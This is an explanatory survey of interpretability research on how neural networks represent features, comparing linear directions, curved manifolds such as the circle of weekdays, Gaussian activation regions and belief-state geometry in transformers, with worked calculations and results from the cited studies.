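In 2024, Smith distinguished a weak form of the "linear representation hypothesis", that *some* of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that *all* of them are. Lee and colleagues found that the evidence supports the weak form for many features and models, but that a few clear counterexamples contradict the strong form. For instance, Csordás and colleagues found that in one type of recurrent network, a token's position determined the size, rather than the direction, of the token's contribution to the activation vector.

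No experiment could refute the weak claim, because a feature without a direction can always count as one of the features the claim does not cover. The number of papers using the hypothesis by name rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025, and many assume it is true to justify their methods. Lee and colleagues would replace the hypothesis with claims about one feature in one layer of one model on a stated set of inputs, with a limit on the permitted error. Each claim should also specify whether the model uses the feature or whether it can merely be read out. The exact choice of feature matters. For example, probes on a model of the board game Othello identified pieces as black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy.

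A more ambitious version, the *strong feature hypothesis*, adds that every direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If so, a complete list of directions would fully describe the network, and researchers could check a model's safety by going through the list. Many uses of sparse autoencoders make sense only if something close to this is true, because they interpret each direction separately, based on the inputs that activate it.

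There are good reasons to doubt that a catalogue of features would fully explain a network. An intermediate result can be essential to a computation without corresponding to anything recognisable in the input or output, as with a counter in a computer program. A network can also follow a rule that none of its activations represents. In the exclusive-or network, for example, an output weight of −2 makes the output zero when both inputs are one. A catalogue of features would list what each of the three units responds to but omit this weight, which the network needs to follow the rule.

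Whether something is a counterexample to the strong claim depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can often redescribe a nonlinear representation as a linear one with more unusual features. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Two perpendicular directions are enough to locate every point on that circle, but neither direction stands for a day.

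## The view that patterns are curved shapes or local regions

Some researchers think that single directions are often too small a unit, and the circle of weekdays has become a standard example. They expect many concepts to occupy curved, low-dimensional shapes in activation space, called *manifolds*, where the position on the shape gives the concept's value. Researchers have found such shapes for dates, quantities, colours and places. These shapes may not contradict the linear view, because a few directions are enough to span the space containing each one. A related proposal divides activation space into local regions, each with a few directions of its own.

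### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and place day j at the angle 2πj/7 on a circle with a radius of 1:

pⱼ = (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.62, −0.78) |

Adding k days rotates a point by 2πk/7 radians. For two days, this means multiplying the point by the matrix with rows (−0.22, −0.97) and (0.97, −0.22). This moves Saturday's point to (1, 0), the point for Monday, so the rotation handles the end of the week without a special rule.

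No single direction puts all seven days in order. If the reading along a direction rose from each day to the next, it would be higher when the week returned to Monday than when it started there, but Monday has only one reading. A direction can order at most five consecutive days, as the second coordinate does from Saturday to Wednesday.

### When a feature cannot be split

Anyone can plot two unrelated features against each other, so a two-dimensional picture does not establish a two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts, a and b. One possibility is that the parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be:

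p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

The other is that the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Part b is then exactly zero for some of the inputs.

The weekday circle cannot be split in either way. Its coordinates are not independent, since the second must be 0 when the first is 1. It is also not a mixture, because a mixture would have a large share of its points on one straight line, and no line passes through more than two of the seven days.

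Real activations scatter around such ideal points, so Engels and colleagues measured reducibility as a matter of degree. Their separability index is the smallest amount of information that the two parts share under any rotation, and is zero for independent parts. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. For weekdays in the language model GPT-2, the values were 0.95 bits and 47.5%.

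To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the entries of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. Training an autoencoder to use few entries at a time favours spreading many of them around a circle, so that neighbouring entries point in similar directions. The researchers ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by a combination of the two indices. The group for weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th, though months came 105th when the indices were combined differently. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes, and did not know whether such features are rare or just hard to recognise.

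### Whether models use the circle

GPT-2 represents days and months as circles but cannot calculate with them. It correctly completed 8 of 49 sentences such as "Two days from Monday is", while Mistral 7B completed 31 and Llama 3 8B completed 29. On the 144 equivalent questions about months, GPT-2 got 10 right, Mistral 7B got 125 and Llama 3 8B got 143.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use their circles. They trained a linear probe to find the plane of the circle in the activation vector for the starting day. They then moved the point in that plane to another day's position and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector. The plane therefore carries most of the information about the day that the later layers use.

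They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and found that its angle determined Mistral's answer. This is weaker evidence for a curved shape than it may seem. If the point has radius r and angle θ, its dot product with day j's vector is

r · cos(θ − 2πj/7)

The day nearest in angle has the largest dot product, whatever the radius, so a model that compared seven directions, one for each day, would also respond to the angle.

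Phrases that fall between two days are better evidence of continuity. Mistral placed "very early on Monday" towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. We would not expect this order from seven separate detectors.

### Counting characters along a curve

Networks can also represent non-repeating quantities along curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains.

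After the first layers, a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in this count. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 nevertheless formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions holding 95% of the variation among them. A helix has both properties. Its points (t, cos t, sin t) lie on a curve, but the first coordinate gives t exactly. A good linear probe therefore does not show that a feature occupies a straight line.

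The model's predictions depended on the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation vector with the average for another count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed. Removing this part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without making any vector much longer than the others. If 150 counts were placed along a straight line, either they would be very close together or some of their vectors would be very long.

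The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. If each were represented along a single dimension, their product would keep growing as the count rose. On a circle, the dot product of points at angles a and b is cos(a − b), which peaks when the angles match. Rotating one point first can move the peak to any chosen difference between the angles. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) that similarly rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the attention score peaks shortly before the line is full. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two.

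Late in the network, the geometry is simpler. The representations of the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. A flat boundary then separates cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. Curved and linear representations can therefore serve different steps of one computation.

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through ten entries of a learned dictionary. One entry was active when the count was about 35 to 55, and another when it was about 45 to 65. Blending the two or three active entries reproduced the curve closely. The researchers consider the ten entries and the curve equally valid descriptions. They found the curve simpler, but finding it took more work and required knowing which quantity to look for. The evidence from outside Anthropic is less settled. HarmlessAI's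 *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), an informal attempt to repeat part of the work on open models, reports at least one result that conflicts with the original.

### Comparing candidate shapes

A curve in a two- or three-dimensional plot can be an accident of the projection. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, therefore compared how well seven candidate shapes fit the same activations. Each shape predicts a distance for every pair of values. For dates, let δ be the difference as a fraction of a year. A straight line predicts the distance δ, which puts 1 January and 31 December furthest apart. A circle with a radius of 1 predicts

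d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

which puts them almost together. For each candidate, the method finds the linear projection W whose distances match the predictions best. It then measures the remaining mismatch, or *stress*, on new examples:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. The shape also depended on the question. For a question about who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters at the end of the prompt. In a separate test on cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than a cylinder and the other alternatives in all three models.

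The scores for different shapes were often close, and identifying the best-scoring shape for each task required 500 rounds of resampling. The logarithmic spacing may also come from the test itself, which used logarithmically spaced durations.

Adding noise to the subspace the method found reduced the model's accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Equal noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace but little evidence of the shape, because noise would also reduce accuracy if the model used two separate directions in the same plane.

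### Mixtures of manifolds

A text usually involves many concepts at once, so a theory of shapes has to explain how they combine. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), the activation vector is a sum of points, one from each active shape:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on shape i, and fᵢ maps that position to a vector in activation space. If a shape is a ray from the origin, each vector on it is a strength times a fixed direction. The formula for directions in the previous section is therefore the special case in which every shape is a ray.

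Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that language models obey this formula exactly. They found curved shapes for ages, temperatures, days and colours in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Colours formed a bowl-like surface on which hue and lightness varied. When they moved the activation vector from one value's average to another's, the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly. But their prompts varied little except the concept, which makes a clean shape easier to find.

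### Capture, tiling and dilution

If concepts occupy curved shapes, sparse autoencoders can represent them in several ways. In one, called *capture*, a small, fixed group of entries spans the whole shape. For example, two entries can capture the weekday circle by acting as its axes. Since their strengths cannot be negative, the strengths for a day at angle θ might be 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, with a constant vector to cancel the added 1s. Both entries help represent all seven days, so neither has a meaning of its own.

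In *tiling*, different entries cover different parts of the shape. In the extreme case, called shattering, the days of the week would have seven entries, each active on one day. Each entry would look just like an ordinary feature with a single meaning, so finding one for Monday does not show that the network represents Monday by an isolated direction.

*Dilution* is a less orderly form of tiling. Many entries overlap: one might respond to Monday and Tuesday, and another to Tuesday through Thursday. No small group of entries accounts for the whole circle.

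Bhalla and colleagues tested whether autoencoders capture synthetic shapes. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions, added up points from a few shapes at a time, and trained autoencoders with 512 entries on the sums. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four entries could be active at once. With fewer active entries the shapes shattered, and with more they became diluted.

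In Llama 3.1 8B, every type of autoencoder tested produced dilution. Rebuilding a shape took many more entries than the shape had dimensions. Some entries for calendar years responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active for one year in every ten. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, uses temperature as an example. One entry that covers part of the temperature curve is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and another covers extreme heat. Both labels are right, but neither shows that the two entries belong to the same scale.

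To find entries that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at when they were active. They set sᵢ to 1 when entry i was active and to −1 when it was not, and fitted a model from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall. A positive Jᵢⱼ means two entries tend to be active together, as in capture, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. Either can indicate a shared shape. This method separated entries for colours, days and temperature, but the measure Engels and colleagues had used, the similarity of the entries' directions, did not. The comparison covered only three entries for each concept. The method also found, without labels, a group for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

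### Activation space as Gaussian regions

Other researchers avoid looking for whole shapes and describe activation space piece by piece. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a statistical model called a *mixture of factor analysers*. It treats the activation vectors as coming from overlapping Gaussian clouds, each of which can vary mainly in a few directions. A vector from cloud k has the form

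x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of the cloud, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions and z gives the position along them. Training adjusts the clouds to make the observed activation vectors as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new vector belongs to each cloud. Unlike the flat-sided regions of a ReLU network, the clouds depend on where activations actually occur.

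Shafran and colleagues fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 clouds, each with ten local directions, to layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some clouds covered a single word. In the cloud for "National", for example, the local directions separated sports leagues from government bodies. Other clouds covered a broad topic, such as film genres. A concept such as emotions could also span several neighbouring clouds. In a sample of 670 clouds, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

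The researchers then tested how well different methods find the part of the activation vector that controls a given property. In all but one of the tests, the property was the continent, language or country that the model associates with a place. In the remaining test, it was the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which changing the selected part had the intended effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) has an advantage because it uses labelled examples to learn the directions themselves.

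| Model and property | Sparse autoencoder | Gaussian mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
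| Llama 3.1, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder every time. But Shafran and colleagues fitted it to the benchmark's own training examples, which may have given it an advantage over autoencoders trained on general text. Using only the clouds' centres was enough for the three properties of places in Gemma, but it cut the score for the answer position from 80% to 39%. The model must therefore encode the answer position mostly by variation within clouds.

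For steering, the researchers moved the activation vector part of the way towards a cloud's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. The mixture's median score was about twice that of autoencoder entries in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although the mixture did poorly at layer 8 of Llama. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than the mixture, as did a steering method trained on labelled examples. The comparison with autoencoders is imperfect because the two methods were tested on different lists of concepts.

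If every combination of independent properties needs its own cloud, there will be too many clouds, just as there would be too many groups of polytopes. Using local directions reduces this problem, and using a sum of shapes avoids it.

### Where the curves come from

The statistics of language may produce many of these shapes. According to Bhalla and colleagues, Karkada and colleagues (2026) showed that symmetries in the data lead to curved representations, in which distances reflect uncertainty between values. Modell and colleagues (2025) also studied how the shapes arise. Their plots of hues, dates and years, which Gurnee and colleagues reproduce, show curves that resemble the seam of a baseball.

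Months show how a symmetry can produce a circle. Suppose that the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that January is as close to December as to February. Give a month a correlation of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the rest. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, looks for lists of numbers that the 12-by-12 table of correlations merely multiplies by a constant. The lists cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12) both have this property, with the constant

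1 + 2 · 0.5 · cos(2π/12) = 1.87

Only a list of twelve equal numbers has a higher constant, which is 2. The strongest component is therefore the same for all months, and the next two arrange the months in a circle. Engels and colleagues found the same order in GPT-2, where the first component measured intensity and the circle usually appeared in the second and third.

The next pair of lists goes round twice a year and has a constant of 1.5. Including it adds ripples to the circle, like those in the curve for character counts. The extra dimensions are useful because a shape's geometry determines which functions of the concept a linear readout can compute, as *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, by Yocum, Allen and colleagues, proves. For example, a flat boundary can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days on a plain circle of weekdays, but it can if the circle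 has enough ripples.

### How much directions can explain

The linear view can accommodate the circle, since the circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions. Engels and colleagues agree, and call the circle nonlinear only because it needs more than one dimension.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain the circle by superposition. They trained the same kind of small network as Elhage and colleagues, but used 10,000 common words as features, each present or absent in a passage from Wikipedia. If wᵢ is the vector for word i, every other word j in the passage adds wᵢ·wⱼ to the value for word i. These additions are interference that the ReLU has to remove when features are mostly unrelated, but they can help with real text. For example, "December" often appears in the same passages as "Christmas", so a positive overlap between their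 vectors raises the value for "Christmas" where it should be high.

The months formed a circle in this network, with seasonal words near the months they occur with, and related words formed clusters. A linear readout without the ReLU recovered the months almost perfectly. The network never did calendar arithmetic, so separate directions for correlated words are enough to produce a circle.

Prieto and colleagues predict that such a shape will fade when the network has enough dimensions to give each word its own. In their experiments, the months stopped forming a circle as the number of dimensions increased. A penalty on large weights favours having words share dimensions, because 10,000 perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a total squared length of 10,000, whereas projecting the words onto 1,000 dimensions gives a total of only 1,000. Language models usually train with such a penalty, but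 they are far more complicated than this network.

Word statistics do not explain every shape. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on modular addition and on the relative positions of American cities, using data in which no pair of numbers or cities was correlated. The networks still formed circles for the numbers and a map of the cities, because addition required sines and cosines and the city task required coordinates. The city network was 93% accurate using only the two coordinates, and removing them reduced its accuracy from 98% to 22%. Prieto and colleagues interpret these shapes as several linear values plotted together.

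GPT-2's circles fit the statistical explanation, since the model has them but can't do the arithmetic. Mistral and Llama have the same circle and also use it in a calculation. Word statistics might have produced the circle, and the models might then have learned to use it during training.

### Steering between two points

The linear and curved accounts differ most clearly on what should happen when researchers steer a model from one value to another. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), adding a fixed vector cannot move every day forward by one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78) and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Rotating by one-seventh of a turn moves each day to the next.

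The path between two points on the circle also matters. On a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day in angle for only 29% of that line, compared with two-thirds of the arc. A straight line from January to July passes through the centre, where all months are equally close. Between neighbouring days, the line stays at least 0.90 from the centre, so the smooth change that Bhalla and colleagues saw between Wednesday and Thursday fits either account.

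If the later layers only compare directions, a point near the centre should make the model's prediction of the day less certain. If they rely on the shape, the output may stop making sense, because the point is unlike any activation they received in training. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) supports the second prediction. Straight paths left the curve and produced unnatural outputs, both in language models and in a video-prediction model. The researchers also searched for changes to the activations that would move the output through its natural sequence of values, and the resulting paths followed the curve.

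Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a similar failure in a model of a car on a hill. The output became garbled along a straight path between the activation vectors for two positions. Some paths crossed the vector for a third position, and the car jumped to that position. Two or three directions could span the space containing these paths, but listing them would not show which points in that space the model can handle.

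Steering can work without following a curve all the way. Shafran and colleagues moved activations in a straight line towards the centre of a cloud and still did better than steering with autoencoder entries in most settings. For many uses, ending at an activation that the model normally produces may matter more than the route.

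## The view that internal geometry encodes beliefs

Researchers found the circle of weekdays and the curve for character counts by inspecting trained models. With the belief view, they can predict a shape before looking at the activations. They start from the process that generated the training data and work out what an ideal observer would need to track to predict that data. The observer's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden causes of what it has seen so far. On this view, a network detects a pattern when the position of its activation vector encodes the beliefs that the pattern justifies. The evidence is strong for small networks trained on artificial processes, where researchers can calculate the correct beliefs, but much weaker for large language models.

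### Why prediction can require beliefs

Suppose a machine has two hidden states and prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. It prints 0 with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Statisticians call this kind of machine a *hidden Markov model* because an observer sees the symbols but not the states.

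If the observer starts with even odds and sees a 0, Bayes' rule gives the first state a probability of

0.5 · 0.8 / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.3) = 0.727

The machine may then switch, so the belief for the next step is 0.9 · 0.727 + 0.1 · 0.273 = 0.682. The probability that the next symbol is also 0 is 0.8 · 0.682 + 0.3 · 0.318 = 0.641.

| Symbols so far | Belief in the first state | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
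|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.439 |
| 0, 0 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| 1, 0 | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| 0, 1 | 0.404 | 0.502 |

The belief in the first state is enough for the best prediction, because it determines the probability of everything the machine might print from then on. The latest symbol is not enough, since "0, 0" and "1, 0" end the same way but lead to different probabilities. Counting the symbols is not enough either, since "1, 0" and "0, 1" have the same counts but also lead to different probabilities.

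The same update works for any number of states. Let η be the row of current probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j. The new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

For the symbol 0, the rows of the table are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying even odds, (0.5, 0.5), by this table gives (0.375, 0.175). Dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives 0.682 and 0.318, as before.

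A belief that assigns probabilities to two states can be represented as a point on a line segment whose ends stand for certainty. With three states it is a point in a triangle, and with more states it is a point in a higher-dimensional simplex. The belief view predicts that a network's activations will contain the pattern of points that an observer's beliefs form in the simplex.

### Different beliefs with the same prediction

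Two beliefs about a machine's state can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random symbol, and repeats. An observer who starts with no idea of the machine's place in the cycle and sees "0, 1" can be sure that the random symbol comes next. After "1, 0", the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. The next symbol has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases, but if it is 0, the symbol after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

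An observer who treated the two beliefs as one would predict the next token just as well, but would make worse predictions a step later. A recurrent network carries only its internal state from one token to the next, so it has to keep such beliefs distinct to predict as well as possible. A transformer can use attention to access earlier tokens, so it could in principle recompute everything at each position. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether it represents belief states.

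### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

If all three states start out equally likely, seeing an A moves the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Whatever the belief was before, an A moves it into a smaller triangle that reaches almost to the corner for A's state. B and C do the same near their own corners. The next symbol maps these three triangles onto nine still smaller ones, and so on. There are 59,049 possible sequences of ten symbols, and the beliefs they lead to form a fractal, a pattern with similar structure at every scale.

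The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict this process. For every possible input, they calculated the correct belief b and recorded the activation vector a, which had 64 entries, near the end of the residual stream. They then fitted one linear map with a constant:

b ≈ Wa + c

When they plotted the fitted beliefs, the fractal appeared.

As a control, the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%, and the fractal still appeared. In another control, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The target was still a fractal, but the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions improved.

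These controls rule out an accident of the fitting, but the fractal could still be the network's output in another form. In this process, the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, so next-symbol probabilities and beliefs contain the same information. The linear map is still a real finding, because under softmax the log-odds, but not the probabilities, are linear in the last activation vector.

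A second process repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. An observer can reach 36 different belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these states in the fitted map with the distances between the correct beliefs and between the correct next-symbol probabilities. The belief distances explained 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95), while the next-symbol distances explained only 31%. The network evidently represents distinctions between beliefs that are not needed to predict the next symbol.

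But the map failed on each layer alone and worked only when the researchers joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. The theory allows the last layer to drop distinctions that no longer affect the output. It is more of a problem for this view that no component of a transformer reads all the layers at once, as this probe did. A transformer can also predict the process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one whose weights Goldstein chose by hand. The linear encoding must therefore be something that training tends to produce.

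The update rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel in a fixed number of layers. As a result, transformers form intermediate fractals that resemble the ideal one but differ from it, according to Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. The paper explains these shapes with a constrained version of the belief update.

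### Beliefs about several causes at once

The dimension of the simplex grows quickly with the number of hidden causes. Five causes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief has 242 dimensions. If the causes are independent, the separate beliefs about each cause determine the joint belief. For example, if one two-state cause is in its first state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, the four joint probabilities are 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. For five three-state causes, separate beliefs need only 5 · 2 = 10 dimensions.

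In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which description transformers use. They ran five such processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all, with nothing in the tokens to mark them as combinations. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to hold 95% of the variation in the activations. After training, it took 11, close to the 10 that separate beliefs require and far from the 135 that a joint belief would need by the same measure. The main network had only 120 dimensions, which might have forced this result, but networks with 480 gave similar results. The five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The starting vectors for the tokens already reflected the hidden combinations before any layer had acted on them.

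Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information as long as the processes remain independent after each token is observed. The researchers broke this condition by replacing a share of the tokens with random ones. An observer then cannot tell whether a token is informative about all five processes or about none, so the beliefs become correlated. At every noise level, the networks' representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later spread into more dimensions and the networks predicted better. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separate beliefs, even when this makes their predictions less accurate. The result shows that the networks learn separate beliefs first, and that enough training on data that doesn't fit them can overcome the bias. As in the three-state experiment,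 each process's beliefs correspond one-to-one with its next-symbol probabilities, so the networks may have been separating those probabilities rather than beliefs.

The result also bears on superposition. Elhage and colleagues attributed overlap between feature vectors to having too few dimensions. But within each process's two-dimensional subspace, activations overlap because the contexts that produce them require similar predictions, and adding dimensions would not remove the overlap.

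Hidden causes often affect each other. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of processes in which each one's output is the other's input, as in a conversation. They proved that if an observer's beliefs about the two processes start out independent, they stay independent, because the observer sees everything that passes between the processes. A linear probe on the last layer of a trained transformer recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any pair of symbol streams can be described as two processes in a feedback loop. Such a description is therefore not evidence that the data came from two separate sources, but it is useful when it needs fewer dimensions. They report that merging symbols into coarser categories can eliminate this reduction in dimensions.

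### Whether networks use the beliefs

In 2024, Shai and colleagues did not test whether a network uses the beliefs that a probe recovers from it. Ehrlich and colleagues did, using a form of patching. They took the belief about one process from a run on a different sequence and wrote it into that process's subspace, leaving the belief about the other process unchanged. They then compared the output with the prediction that Bayes' rule gives for the new pair of beliefs. The patch closed about 98% of the gap between that prediction and what an edit with no effect would give. Blending the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions. These results are much better evidence that the network uses the beliefs than a probe score is, though such steering worked less well for some of the processes they tried.

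A network can also produce nearly correct predictions without holding the complete belief in one place. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 weights and biases, on groups of three symbols: a cause and its two effects. A hidden coin flip sets the cause to plus or minus, and each effect matches it with probability p. The symbols appear in random order, so the network often has to infer the cause from its effects.

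With p = 0.8, one plus effect makes the odds of a plus cause 4 to 1, two plus effects make them 16 to 1, and one plus and one minus leave them even. On the log-odds scale, the evidence from each effect adds, giving totals of 1.39, 2.77 and 0. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the belief about the cause, but the position along it reflects the sign of the evidence and not its amount. The position is the same for one plus effect as for two because attention averages the symbols it combines, and the average of two pluses is a plus.

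The amount by which a second effect changes the log-odds comes from the final normalisation, which divides the activation vector by its overall size. Part of the vector identifies which of the three variables have appeared, and the vectors for the three variables add up to zero. The average of any two is therefore minus half the third. If the three were equally long and made up the vector's whole size, a second effect would halve that size, and the division would double the log-odds, as Bayes' rule requires. In practice, other components also contribute to the vector's size. For one set of symbols, the researchers withheld from training the cases where the network must infer the cause from both effects. In those cases the vector shrank only 67% as much as it did for the other sets, and the log-odds less than doubled.

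Moving the activations along the belief direction changed the networks' predictions for both the cause and the unseen second effect. With p = 0.8, an 80% belief in a plus cause should give the second effect a 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 68% probability of being plus. The predictions stayed close to this relation across the range of edits, so the networks used the belief much as Bayes' rule prescribes, even though a probe along this direction would find three belief values and an ideal observer has five.

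### Bayesian wind tunnels

Memory is an obvious rival explanation for success on artificial data, since a network might store its training sequences instead of updating beliefs. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, designed tasks that exclude it and call them *Bayesian wind tunnels*. In one task, each sequence has its own secret code that pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The pairs appear one by one, and no input repeats, so after k − 1 pairs the correct belief is uniform over the outputs not yet used. Its entropy is

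log₂(20 − k + 1)

The uncertainty is 4.32 bits at the start and 1 bit when two outputs remain. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and training used 100,000 of them. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states. The network receives that model's probabilities at the start of the sequence.

The entropy of small transformers' predictions was within about a thousandth of a bit of the correct answer's. The predicted probabilities were also close to the correct ones, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 on the hidden Markov task. The paper also reports a total variation distance of 0.018 on that task, but by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small allows a distance of at most about 0.007. At least one of the two figures is therefore wrong, though both are small.

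Agarwal and colleagues divide belief updating into three parts and examine which kinds of network can do each. *Accumulation* adds up evidence about a fixed cause, as in the secret code. *Transport* updates the belief as the hidden state changes. *Binding* retrieves an earlier item by its content, such as the word that came with a given cue.

| Network | Accumulation | Transport | Binding (accuracy with 16 pairs) |
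|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | yes | 100% |
| Mamba | yes | yes | 97.8% |
| LSTM | yes | no | 0.5% |
| Plain feedforward network | no | no | no |

Mamba and the LSTM both process a sequence in order and carry a running state. The LSTM, the older design, scored 0.5%, the same as guessing. Mamba did best on the hidden Markov task, and the activations in its last layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

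The conclusion about LSTMs looks too general. The factoring experiments by Shai and colleagues included LSTMs, and linear maps recovered the beliefs about all five processes from them, even though the hidden states in those processes also change. One difference is that their networks saw the same processes throughout training, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' networks had to read new rules at the start of each sequence. LSTMs may struggle to apply rules they have just read, rather than to update beliefs.

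### Belief curves in Llama

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Language models have far larger vocabularies, and Shai and colleagues expect that the belief simplex for real text would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A model could represent these beliefs only in compressed form, perhaps as separate beliefs about separate causes. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text. The theory also covers any sequential data if the hidden Markov model may have infinitely many states, so it is hard to see what natural text could refute it.

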